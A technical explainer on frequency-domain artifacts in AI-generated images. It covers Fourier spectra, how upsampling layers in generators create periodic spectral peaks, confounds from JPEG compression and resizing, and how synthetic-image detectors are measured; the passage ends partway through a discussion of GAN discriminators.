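# Frequency-Domain Artifacts in AI-Generated Images: Causes, Diagnosis and Detection

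## What is an image's frequency spectrum, and what does a photograph's look like?

Frequency-domain artifacts are statistical irregularities that AI image generators leave in the fine structure of their pictures. Most are too faint to see, but they show up in a picture's frequency spectrum, which measures how strongly the picture contains patterns of each fineness and direction. Some appear as isolated bright points, caused by a pattern that repeats every few pixels. Others appear as too little or too much fine detail, or as a spectrum that bends the wrong way near its high-frequency end. Developers use these artifacts to find faults in a generator, and forensic analysts use them as evidence that a picture did not come from a camera.

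Invisible evidence matters because people have become poor at spotting AI-generated images by eye. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial generator, about 71% of the time. For generators released since 2025, the figure is 54%, little better than chance. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, found a success rate of 62% over about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. That rate is also low, though it covers both real and generated pictures and so isn't directly comparable with Das's figures.

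### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Spatial frequency is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance in an image. A sky that pales gradually toward the horizon has low frequencies, while grass or woven cloth has high ones because it switches between light and dark every few pixels. The usual unit is cycles per pixel, so a pattern that repeats every eight pixels has a frequency of 1/8.

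The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform finds these patterns. It takes an $M \times N$ grid of brightness values $x(m,n)$ and returns a grid of complex numbers of the same size:

$$X(k,l)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{km}{M}+\frac{ln}{N}\right)}$$

For each pair $(k,l)$, the formula multiplies the image by a wave with $k$ cycles along one side and $l$ along the other, then adds the products, which reinforce each other if the image contains that wave and cancel otherwise.

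Each result has a magnitude $|X(k,l)|$, the strength of the wave, and a phase, the angle that sets where the wave's crests fall. The magnitudes and phases together are enough to rebuild the image exactly. Nearly every plot in this field shows either magnitude or power, which is the squared magnitude $|X(k,l)|^2$, and leaves out the phase.

This loss matters because phase holds most of the information about where edges and objects are, so two images with almost the same power spectrum can look completely different. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes an experiment on fatty and dense medical images, which look different although their magnitudes are similar. When researchers swapped magnitude and phase between the two classes, viewers' visual after-effects matched the class that supplied the phase.

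The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates between white and black at every pixel, as in the eight-pixel row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Its one-dimensional transform is $X(k)=\sum_n x(n)e^{-2\pi i kn/8}$, and only the white pixels, at $n=0,2,4,6$, contribute to the sum.

- At $k=0$ every term equals 1, so $X(0)=4$. Divided by eight, this is the average brightness, one half.
- At $k=1$ the terms are $1,-i,-1,i$, which add to zero. The sums at $k=2$ and $k=3$ vanish in the same way, as do their mirror images at $k=5$, 6 and 7.
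- At $k=4$ every term is 1 again, so $X(4)=4$.

Apart from its average, the row contains only the frequency $k=4$. That is four cycles in eight pixels, or one cycle every two pixels, which is the Nyquist frequency, the highest the grid can represent. A faster wave sampled on the grid appears as a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. For example, a wave with five cycles in eight pixels takes the same values at the pixels as a wave with three, since $\cos(2\pi\cdot 5n/8)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 3n/8)$ for every integer $n$.

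Plots of the full spectrum usually put zero frequency at the center. A point's distance from the center shows how fine a pattern is, and its angle shows the direction in which the pattern varies. The edges of the plot lie at the Nyquist frequency, and the corners represent the checkerboard pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel both across and down. The two halves of the plot mirror each other through the center because pixel values are real numbers.

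Such plots often show a bright cross through the middle, which the method itself produces. The transform treats the image as a tile that repeats forever, so the right edge meets the left edge and the bottom meets the top. The sudden jumps where these edges meet create the cross. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) attributes the central lines in its plots to these borders and advises ignoring them. Fading the image out toward its borders before the transform weakens the cross.

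The discrete cosine transform (DCT) avoids most of the border problem. It describes the image with cosines alone:

$$C(k,l)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{M}\left(m+\tfrac12\right)k\right]\cos\!\left[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac12\right)l\right]$$

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) in effect reflects the image at its borders instead of repeating it, so no jump arises there. Its results are real numbers, which are convenient as input to a detector, and the JPEG format uses the same transform on small blocks. Each DCT coefficient corresponds to a product of two cosines, which contains equal parts of a wave that leans left and a wave that leans right, so a single coefficient doesn't distinguish one diagonal from the other. A coefficient also mixes a pattern's strength with its position, so it changes when the pattern shifts by a pixel or two.

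### The radial spectrum

Two-dimensional spectra are hard to compare, so most studies average the power over all directions at each distance from the center. The result is the radial spectrum, a single curve of power against frequency that makes a shortage of fine detail easy to see. Its high-frequency end is called the spectral tail.

Where the curve ends depends on who drew it. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, define the distance for an image of height $H$ and width $W$ as

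$$r=\sqrt{\frac{k^2+l^2}{\tfrac14\left(H^2+W^2\right)}}$$

so that $r=1$ is the corner of the spectrum. They call that corner the Nyquist frequency, although for a pattern that runs straight across or straight down the limit comes earlier. In a square image it comes at $r=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Everything beyond is diagonal detail, because circles of that size touch the square only near its corners. The last 29% of the axis holds about 21% of all the coefficients, and none of them describes a horizontal or vertical pattern.

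Because of this choice, the "tail" of a spectrum may cover different frequencies in different papers. Schwarz and colleagues describe an earlier detector by Dzanic and colleagues that fits a curve to the spectrum above $r=0.75$ and classifies images by the curve's shape. On square images, that range contains only diagonal detail. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, end their axis at 0.5 cycles per pixel, where all directions are still present.

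Radial averaging also hides isolated peaks. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, the ring at 0.25 cycles per pixel contains about 1,600 coefficients. If one peak and its mirror image each have a hundred times the power of their neighbours, the ring's average rises by only about 12%, which is barely visible on a logarithmic plot. Radial averaging also removes information about direction, so Corvi and colleagues add an angular spectrum. They discard the lowest frequencies and average the rest within 16 wedges, each covering a range of directions.

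### How power falls in photographs

Photographs vary endlessly in what they show, yet their radial spectra are alike. Power falls roughly as

$$S(f)\propto\frac{1}{f^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\approx2$$

where $f$ is spatial frequency. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter, and on a plot with logarithmic axes the curve becomes a straight line with a slope near −2. With $\alpha=2$ exactly, each doubling of frequency also contains the same total power, because the larger ring has four times as many coefficients. Zooming in or out then leaves the statistics unchanged.

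*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) traces the observation to 1987 and gives the standard explanation that a photograph is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts an experiment by the physicist Daniel Ruderman that is consistent with this explanation. Ruderman reduced greyscale photographs to pure black and white, which destroyed nearly all the shading but kept many outlines. The exponent changed by only about 0.01.

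The value 2 is an average over scenes, however, and some subjects are far from it. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* (Koch, Denzler and Redies, 2010) reports an $\alpha$ of 2.03 for 208 natural scenes, 2.75 for household and laboratory objects, 2.90 for plants and 3.54 for 3,313 photographs of faces. The plain bright background behind the faces probably accounts for part of their steep slope. Many of the best-known generators produce faces, and comparing their output with a generic $1/f^2$ line would show a lack of fine detail that is also found in real portraits.

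The measured value of $\alpha$ also depends on the software. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* puts the typical value for natural scenes closer to 2.4, and compares three established programs that measure the slope. On 1,000 images, the programs' results correlated at only 0.77 to 0.84. The programs differ in how they crop and resize images, and in which frequencies they exclude as unreliable. Koch and colleagues, for instance, fitted their line between 10 and 256 cycles per image on pictures 1,024 pixels wide. That range ends at 0.25 cycles per pixel, half the Nyquist frequency, while many generator traces lie at higher frequencies. Corvi and colleagues examined 0.2 to 0.5 cycles per pixel and found that real images in several widely used collections still followed the power law almost perfectly. A difference in slope between real and generated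 images is meaningful only if both were prepared the same way and measured with the same program.

Power also varies with direction. Koch and colleagues found more of it along the horizontal and vertical axes than along the diagonals in photographs of scenes, faces and objects, even after they had faded out the image borders. Plants photographed from above were the exception, having no natural upright. *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences* shows where the bias comes from outdoors: in an open field the horizon contributes by far the most, while in a forest vertical contours contribute about as much as the horizon. (A horizontal line varies only from top to bottom, so its power lies on the spectrum's vertical axis.)

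### Bringing out faint traces

A generator's marks are faint, regular textures, and they are hard to see because, under the power law, a photograph's low-frequency waves are much stronger. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide with $\alpha=2$, a wave that completes one cycle across the picture has about 260,000 times the power of a wave at the Nyquist frequency.

Analysts therefore remove the content first. They run a denoising or smoothing filter $\mathcal D$ over the image and subtract the result:

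$$r(m,n)=x(m,n)-\mathcal D\big(x(m,n)\big)$$

The remainder, called the noise residual, contains grain, some edges, and any faint pattern the generator or camera added. Corvi and colleagues use a neural network as the denoiser. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) does the same for its main plots, but its deliberately simple detector uses a fixed 11-by-11-pixel filter that responds to sharp local changes. The residual is good for finding peaks but bad for judging how much fine detail an image has overall, because its spectrum also depends on how much of each frequency the chosen denoiser or filter removes.

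One residual is often still too noisy, and the next step is to average the power spectra of many. For $I$ images,

$$S(k,l)=\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}|X_i(k,l)|^2$$

Averaging spectra over many images spreads the power from edges into a smooth background, because edges fall in different places in different pictures. A pattern that every image shares adds up at the same frequency each time. Corvi and colleagues average 1,000 images per source. If the images behaved like independent samples of noise, this would shrink the random fluctuation at each frequency by a factor of about 32, so an excess of 20% would be plain in the average but lost in any single picture. A clear peak in a published average is therefore evidence about the generator, but a single image from that generator may not show it.

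Autocorrelation looks for the same regularities without leaving the pixel grid. It multiplies each pixel by the pixel a fixed distance away and averages the products over the image:

$$R(\Delta m,\Delta n)=\big\langle x(m,n)\,x(m+\Delta m,n+\Delta n)\big\rangle$$

If a texture repeats every eight pixels, $R$ rises at shifts of 8, 16, 24 and so on. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so in theory each can be computed from the other, and both discard phase. In practice it helps to look at both, because a pattern with a long repeat distance produces many closely spaced peaks in the spectrum but only a few, widely spaced peaks in the autocorrelation. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues found that some recent generators they tested had much weaker spectral peaks, but the autocorrelation of their residuals still showed unnatural regular patterns.

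### Marks that cameras and files leave

Real photographs also have artifacts in their spectra, the simplest of which comes from sensor noise. This noise varies almost independently from pixel to pixel, so its power is nearly the same at all frequencies. Where the scene's power drops below that level, the radial spectrum flattens. A dim indoor photograph may therefore have a raised high-frequency tail without being AI-generated.

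JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds the DCT coefficients of each block separately. Small mismatches at the block borders form a grid, which produces peaks in the spectrum at multiples of 1/8 cycle per pixel. Corvi and colleagues found JPEG traces in the residuals of ImageNet, FFHQ and LAION, three collections of real images widely used for training. Mandelli and colleagues note that peaks in synthetic images typically correspond to repeats of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, so a peak at 1/8 may come from a generator or from an ordinary JPEG photograph. They kept their own test images uncompressed for this reason. JPEG compression is a major source of error for detectors outside the laboratory.

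Resizing uses interpolation, which computes new pixels as weighted averages of old ones. This can leave a periodic pattern that depends on the scale factor, and it usually removes fine detail. All the images in FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, have been interpolated. Corvi and colleagues found that FFHQ's radial spectrum was very close to those of some generators trained on it, but they saw no such match for the other collections. The generators may have learned to imitate the spectrum of resized photographs, which is easier than imitating photographs straight from a camera.

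### Where generators make their pixels

Most of the research is on four families of generator. For frequency traces, the important difference between them is which step produces the final pixels.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell such pictures from real ones. Each improves in response to the other. A typical generator first turns the random numbers into a very small grid of values. Successive layers then enlarge the grid, often doubling its sides each time, until it reaches the size of the image. This enlargement, called upsampling, is the step that can leave regular spectral peaks. The generator produces the image in a single pass. The StyleGAN models, known for generating faces, are GANs.

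A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and running a network many times to remove it gradually. Developers train the network by adding noise to real images and teaching it to remove that noise. In the basic form of the method, the network works directly on pixels, so every step produces a full-size grid of pixels, and the last grid is the image. OpenAI's ADM and GLIDE work this way.

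Running a large network many times at full image size takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known, reduce this by working on a compressed code. They rely on an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The usual kind, the variational autoencoder (VAE), also keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution. The diffusion process produces only a new code. The decoder then makes all the pixels in one pass, enlarging each side of the grid by a factor such as four or eight. Researchers can also pass a real photograph through the autoencoder to get a near-copy. The decoder has made every pixel of this copy but the diffusion process has played no part, so researchers can use it to study the decoder's traces separately from those of the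 diffusion process.

Autoregressive models with a visual decoder build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds text. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes two stages of training. First, developers train an encoder and a decoder together with a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors. The system replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in the codebook, so an image becomes a grid of entry numbers. Developers then freeze these parts and train another model to predict each number from the ones before it. To generate an image, that model produces the numbers and the decoder turns them into pixels. Corvi and colleagues found similar artifacts in Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, two systems of this design trained on different images, which suggests that the artifacts come from the architecture.

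### Measuring how well a detector works

A detector gives each image a score, and its user picks a threshold above which an image counts as synthetic. The detection rate is the share of synthetic images above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of real images above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a random synthetic image scores higher than a random real one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

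AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the scores of real and synthetic images follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.90. The detector then finds about 57% of the synthetic images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and about 30% at a rate of 1%.

The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate is closer to what a user needs to know. Mandelli and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their simple detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of a separate collection of real images, then counted how many synthetic images it caught. Even a 5% false alarm rate can be too high. If a website receives 10,000 pictures and 100 are synthetic, a detector that catches 90% of the synthetic ones at that rate flags 90 synthetic pictures and 495 real ones.

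## Why does upsampling inside a generator leave regular peaks?

When a layer doubles the width of a grid of values, it has to fill the new positions, which make up half of each row. *The Devil is in the Upsampling* (2023) splits all the common methods for doing this into the same two steps. The layer puts zeros in the new positions, then runs a filter along the row to spread the old values into them. The zeros add copies of the row's spectrum at high frequencies. Any part of those copies that the filter doesn't remove passes into the image as a false pattern, and the strongest of these patterns repeat at a fixed interval.

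### Inserting zeros copies the spectrum

Take a row $x(n)$ of $N$ values with transform $X(k)$. Inserting a zero after each value gives a row $y$ of $2N$ values, with $y(2n)=x(n)$ and $y(2n+1)=0$. The zeros contribute nothing to the transform of $y$, so

$$Y(k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\frac{k\,(2n)}{2N}}=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\frac{kn}{N}}=X(k \bmod N)$$

The twos cancel and leave the formula for the original row's spectrum. But $k$ now runs up to $2N-1$, and the exponential repeats every $N$ steps of $k$, so the original spectrum appears twice.

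For example, the row [1, 2, 3, 2] has the transform [8, −2, 0, −2]. Inserting zeros gives [1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0], whose transform is [8, −2, 0, −2, 8, −2, 0, −2]. The 8 at $k=0$, which represents the average brightness, reappears at $k=4$, the Nyquist frequency, because every other value in the new row is zero. The original row's only wave, which has one cycle across the row, also gains a spurious copy with three cycles.

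Doubling a two-dimensional grid produces three false copies of the average: one alternates from column to column, one from row to row, and one in a checkerboard. This follows from a proof by Tang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Defects of Convolutional Decoder Networks in Frequency Representation*, that enlarging a grid by any whole factor repeats the strength at zero frequency at every multiple of the old grid size, in both directions.

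The copied average matters most because the average is usually the strongest component. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), which analyses the same layers in music generators, gives two reasons why this is also true inside a network. Layers add a learned constant, called a bias, to their output. Many also apply an activation function called ReLU, which raises the average by replacing negative values with zero. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) describes a test of this on Demucs, a network that separates a song into its instruments. Before training, Demucs turned white noise into sound with steady false tones. Removing the biases and the first layer's ReLUs made the tones much weaker, although the upsampling layers were unchanged.

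The copied average also falls at the same frequency in every image, while the copies of other waves move with the content. Averaging the spectra of many images therefore leaves a sharp peak at that frequency.

### What a fixed filter removes

Nearest-neighbour filling repeats each value, which is the same as inserting zeros and applying the filter [1, 1]. This turns the example into [1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2]. Linear filling puts the mean of the two neighbours in each gap, which is the same as inserting zeros and applying the filter [½, 1, ½]. If the row wraps around at its ends, the result is [1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5].

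A filter multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, called the filter's response. Here the size of the response is $2|\cos(\pi k/8)|$ for nearest-neighbour filling and $1+\cos(\pi k/4)$ for linear filling. The table compares the resulting magnitudes with those from an ideal low-pass filter, which would keep the original waves at full strength and remove every copy.

| Cycles in the row | Zeros inserted | Nearest neighbour | Linear | Ideal |
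|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 (real wave) | 2 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (copy of the wave) | 2 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 4 (copy of the average) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both filters remove the copy at the Nyquist frequency completely, so neither leaves a checkerboard. At the next frequency down, nearest-neighbour filling leaves a magnitude of 1.53, which appears as blocky steps. Linear filling leaves only 0.59 there, but it weakens the real wave more, to 3.41 instead of 4.

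The same trade-off appears in trained networks. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, trained a small autoencoder that halved the resolution of real images and then restored it with a single upsampling step. The output had too little high-frequency power with interpolation and far too much with transposed convolution, which learns its filter.

### Transposed convolution and uneven overlap

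A transposed convolution upsamples by a factor called the stride. It inserts zeros and then applies a learned filter, called the kernel. Equivalently, it places a copy of the kernel in the output for each input value, scaled by that value. Neighboring copies start one stride apart and add where they overlap.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) pointed out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the stamps often overlap unevenly. Suppose every input value and kernel weight is 1.

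- With stride 2 and a kernel of size 3, a new stamp begins on the last pixel of the one before. Pixels alternately receive two contributions and one, and the output is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions the patterns along the two axes multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.
- With stride 2 and a kernel of size 4, every pixel receives two contributions. The output is flat except at the borders.

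The overlap is uniform when the stride divides the kernel size, but the output can still vary because learned weights are rarely all equal. With stride 2, a kernel $[a,b,c,d]$ turns a constant input of 1 into $a+c$ at even positions and $b+d$ at odd ones. The weights [0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1] give 0.9 and 1.0, so the output alternates about 5% below and above its mean. Consistent with this, Odena and colleagues still saw checkerboards in models with uniform overlap, though milder ones.

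Uneven overlap does not always leave a checkerboard. The linear filter [½, 1, ½], applied with stride 2, overlaps unevenly but leaves no checkerboard because its middle weight equals the sum of the outer two. *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts* (2018) gives the exact condition. The weights must add up to the same total at every output position. Equivalently, the kernel must contain the nearest-neighbour filter as a factor. For instance, applying the nearest-neighbour filter [1, 1] and then [½, ½] is the same as applying [½, 1, ½].

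For stride 2, the difference between the two sums, $(a+c)-(b+d)$, is also the kernel's response at the Nyquist frequency. Uneven sums in the pixel domain and a surviving copy of the average in the spectrum are therefore the same fault.

Sub-pixel convolution, another common upsampling layer, avoids overlap. It computes the interleaved output positions with separate filters, then shuffles the results into place. But the filters can still have different sums, and *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* shows that these layers produce false tones too.

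Odena and colleagues also explain why checkerboards are most visible in strong colours. A layer can produce the average colour from its bias alone, without the kernel. The further a colour is from that average, the more the kernel has to contribute, and any unevenness in its contribution grows in proportion.

### Why a learned filter need not be a clean low-pass filter

Training starts from random weights, whose sums almost never match. It then adjusts the weights to improve an objective that usually has no term for the spectrum. A flat output also needs the sums to balance across all the channels that a layer adds together. Odena and colleagues note that this requirement rules out many filters the layer could otherwise use, and so reduces what the network can express.

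Kernels are also short. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* points out that the response of a kernel with three to seven weights changes slowly across the spectrum. A short kernel can have a zero exactly at the Nyquist frequency, as [1, 1] does, but it can't remove the whole upper band without also weakening real detail just below it. When Durall and colleagues added a penalty for spectral errors to their autoencoder's training, a single layer of 3-by-3 filters could not correct the spectrum, but three layers of 5-by-5 filters greatly reduced the error.

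Removing the copies completely might not be desirable. The smaller grid contains nothing above its own Nyquist frequency, so an upsampling layer can only get finer detail by reshaping the copies, though activation functions can also create some. In *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) replaced transposed convolution in WaveGAN, a GAN that generates sound. The output sounded similar with nearest-neighbour filling but poor with linear and cubic interpolation, which suppress the copies more strongly. They suggest that the copies may be crucial for fine detail, perhaps more so in audio than in images.

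In a GAN, the discriminator can also cause checkerboards. The generator learns from gradients, which pass backwards through the discriminator and indicate how each pixel should change. If a discriminator layer skips every other position in the forward pass, its backward pass is a transposed convolution. Odena and colleagues tested this with a generator that had no bias for or against checkerboards. A discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer led to strong patterns with a period of two pixels, while one with an ordinary first layer led to very mild ones. So a peak at the Nyquist frequency doesn't prove that the generator uses transposed convolution.

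### Several doublings in a row

When a generator doubles its grid several times, each doubling enlarges the patterns left by earlier ones. A checkerboard with a period of two pixels has a period of four after the next doubling, then eight, then sixteen. Inserting more zeros also copies the existing peaks with the rest of the spectrum. Inserting zeros twice into the example row gives a spectrum that repeats [8, −2, 0, −2] four times. The average now appears at $k=0$, 4, 8 and 12 in a row of sixteen, and its three copies correspond to patterns that repeat every four or two pixels.

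The table shows which doubling first creates each peak along one axis of the final image.

| Doubling | Pattern repeats every | New peaks, in cycles per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 2 pixels | 1/2 |
| Second to last | 4 pixels | 1/4 |
| Third to last | 8 pixels | 1/8, 3/8 |
| Fourth to last | 16 pixels | 1/16, 3/16, 5/16, 7/16 |

After four doublings, peaks can appear at every multiple of 1/16 cycle per pixel, forming a square lattice in the two-dimensional spectrum. This explains the repeats of 4, 8 and 16 pixels that Mandelli and colleagues describe, including the 8-pixel repeat, which is easily confused with JPEG's.

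The table gives only the positions of the peaks. Their heights depend on the filters. An activation function can also change the heights, but it can't create peaks between the lattice points. If a pattern repeats every sixteen pixels, applying the same function to every pixel gives another pattern that repeats every sixteen pixels. Tang and colleagues derived their results without activation functions, then found the predicted repetition in an autoencoder that used ReLU.

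Larger strides follow the same rule. EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, upsamples by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* calculates that this allows 161 peaks, counting the one at zero frequency.

### Tracing the peaks to the operation

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, connected this analysis to the peaks in GAN images. They studied GANs that translate one kind of picture into another, such as a horse into a zebra, and compared the spectrum of a real face with that of a fake face generated from it. The fake had bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height. With zero frequency at the center, those positions correspond to 1/4 cycle per pixel, or a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The generator doubled the resolution twice in a row,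 which should produce a peak at exactly that frequency.

That match comes from a single example, but Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the traces in copies of real photographs. They trained a GAN-style generator to return its input unchanged. The copies looked very similar to the originals, but their spectra contained the artifacts. They then used these copies to train a detector. They also note that nearest-neighbour filling reduces the traces but does not eliminate them.

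Odena and colleagues had already changed the suspected cause directly. They built versions of a GAN that differed only in how they upsampled.

- With transposed convolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns with periods of two and four pixels.
- With transposed convolution in the last layer only, the four-pixel pattern disappeared.
- When every layer used nearest-neighbour filling followed by an ordinary convolution, no checkerboard was visible.

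The same differences appeared in the output of untrained networks with random weights, so neither the training images nor the adversarial training could have caused them. However, these comparisons were made by eye, and an averaged spectrum might still show a trace too faint to see in the pictures.

WaveGAN gives an even simpler demonstration because it generates sound instead of images. The network starts with 16 values and quadruples the length five times, to 16,384 samples, about one second of sound at 16,000 samples per second. Donahue and colleagues fed unit impulses into its first convolutional layer. An impulse is a single 1 surrounded by zeros and contains every frequency equally, so any peak in the output must come from the network. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of random weights and averaged the resulting spectra.

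Sharp peaks appeared at multiples of 250 Hz, 1 kHz and 4 kHz, the sampling rates of the signals entering the last three layers. Inserting zeros between samples copies a signal's average to multiples of its old rate. Each layer enlarges the signal by four, so the patterns repeat every 64, 16 and 4 samples. Trained versions often hummed near the musical note B, at about 247 Hz and its octaves. A long filter added after the output and trained with the rest of the network learned to cut the frequencies of these artifacts.

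More recent work finds the same behaviour in newer audio systems. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports regular ripples in the spectrum of EnCodec's impulse response. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* compares four trained versions of DAC, another neural audio compressor. Two were trained on the same music collection from different random starting weights, and the other two were each trained on a different collection. All four produced peaks at the same frequencies, and only the heights differed. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) used such peaks to recognise songs from version 5 of Suno, a commercial music generator.

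## Is upsampling the whole reason GANs get high frequencies wrong?

Besides regular peaks, GAN images tend to have too much or too little power at the highest frequencies, where the radial spectrum often stops falling. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed three explanations: the generator's upsampling, the learned filters that follow it, and the discriminator. If upsampling were the only cause, replacing the upsampling layers would fix the problem.

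### Wrong level and wrong slope

Durall and colleagues argued in 2020 that upsampling causes GANs' high-frequency errors. They trained four GANs on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, and all four produced images whose spectra differed from those of real photographs at high frequencies. The GANs had different training objectives, but all used transposed convolution to upsample. The single upsampling step in their small autoencoder had also distorted the spectrum. They concluded that training other networks on generated images was "fundamentally flawed".

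Their remedy was an extra term in the generator's objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{spec}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{spec}}=-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\Big[A^{\text{real}}_r\log A^{\text{out}}_r+(1-A^{\text{real}}_r)\log(1-A^{\text{out}}_r)\Big]$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}$ is the radial spectrum of a generated image, scaled so that its value at zero frequency is 1. $A^{\text{real}}$ is the average for 1,000 photographs, $R$ is the number of frequencies, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The term is smallest when the two curves coincide. Durall and colleagues also added three layers of 5-by-5 filters after the last upsampling step. The spectra then matched much better and training became more stable, but because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one caused the improvements.

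The slope of the spectrum's tail seemed to be a separate problem. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) compared real photographs with images from three GANs and two generators built on autoencoders. Above $r=0.75$, the magnitude in real face photographs fell with roughly the fourth power of frequency before leveling off near the end. In most of the generated images, the exponent was below 1, so the tail was almost flat. StyleGAN2 was a partial exception because its tail flattened only closer to the corner of the spectrum.

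If magnitude falls as the fourth power of frequency, power falls as the eighth, far steeper than the $1/f^2$ typical of photographs. The range above 0.75 contains only diagonal detail, and the photographs came from FFHQ, whose images have all been interpolated. So part of the mismatch may come from how the photographs were prepared.

The five generators differed greatly in how much high-frequency power they produced, yet all had too shallow a slope. Dzanic and colleagues therefore doubted that upsampling caused the slope. To test whether regularization, a safeguard against overfitting, was hindering the learning of fine detail, they continued training one of the models with and without it and saw almost no difference. They thought the filters were the most likely cause.

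### Limits of the learned filters

That idea came from Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. A filter with $k$ weights on each side has only $k^2$ numbers with which to set its response at all $d^2$ frequencies of a $d\times d$ grid. Its responses at neighbouring frequencies can't be independent. For two diagonal neighbours, assuming independent random starting weights, the correlation between the responses is

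$$|\rho|=\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2\sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

With a 5-by-5 filter, this gives 0.23 on an 8-by-8 grid, 0.73 on a 16-by-16 grid and 0.995 on a 128-by-128 grid. Every layer can help shape the low frequencies, but only the last layers work on grids fine enough to hold the highest frequencies without aliasing, so the most constrained filters have to shape the finest detail.

Photographs contain little high-frequency power, which could by itself explain why GANs learn it badly. To rule this out, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal multiplied every training image of a face by $\cos(\pi(x+y))$, a checkerboard of +1 and −1. This swaps low and high frequencies without losing information, since a second multiplication restores the picture. They trained three GANs on the altered images, swapped the output's frequencies back, and measured its Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the features an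 image-recognition network extracts from real and generated pictures, and lower values are better.

| GAN | Ordinary faces | Shifted faces | Shifted faces, shifted generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 21.0 | 328.7 | 20.7 |
| PG-GAN | 8.7 | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.1 | 343.6 | 7.2 |

WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2 failed completely on the shifted faces, while PG-GAN got moderately worse. For the last column, the generator's output was multiplied by the same checkerboard, so the network itself only had to produce an ordinary low-frequency face. The FID then recovered almost fully for WGAN-GP and StyleGAN2. Because the discriminators were still judging high-frequency images, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal took this recovery as evidence that the bias lies mainly in the generator.

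That inference holds only for strong high frequencies. Shifting moves most of an image's power to the highest frequencies, which are normally very weak. A discriminator might handle the shifted images but fail on ordinary photographs.

### The discriminator's training signal

A GAN's generator learns only through the discriminator, so if changing some feature of an image leaves the discriminator's output the same, the generator isn't trained to get that feature right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *SSD-GAN* that this happens with high frequencies because discriminators repeatedly shrink the image. Blurring before each reduction removes fine detail, while shrinking without blurring causes aliasing, which folds the detail into lower frequencies where it is no longer usable.

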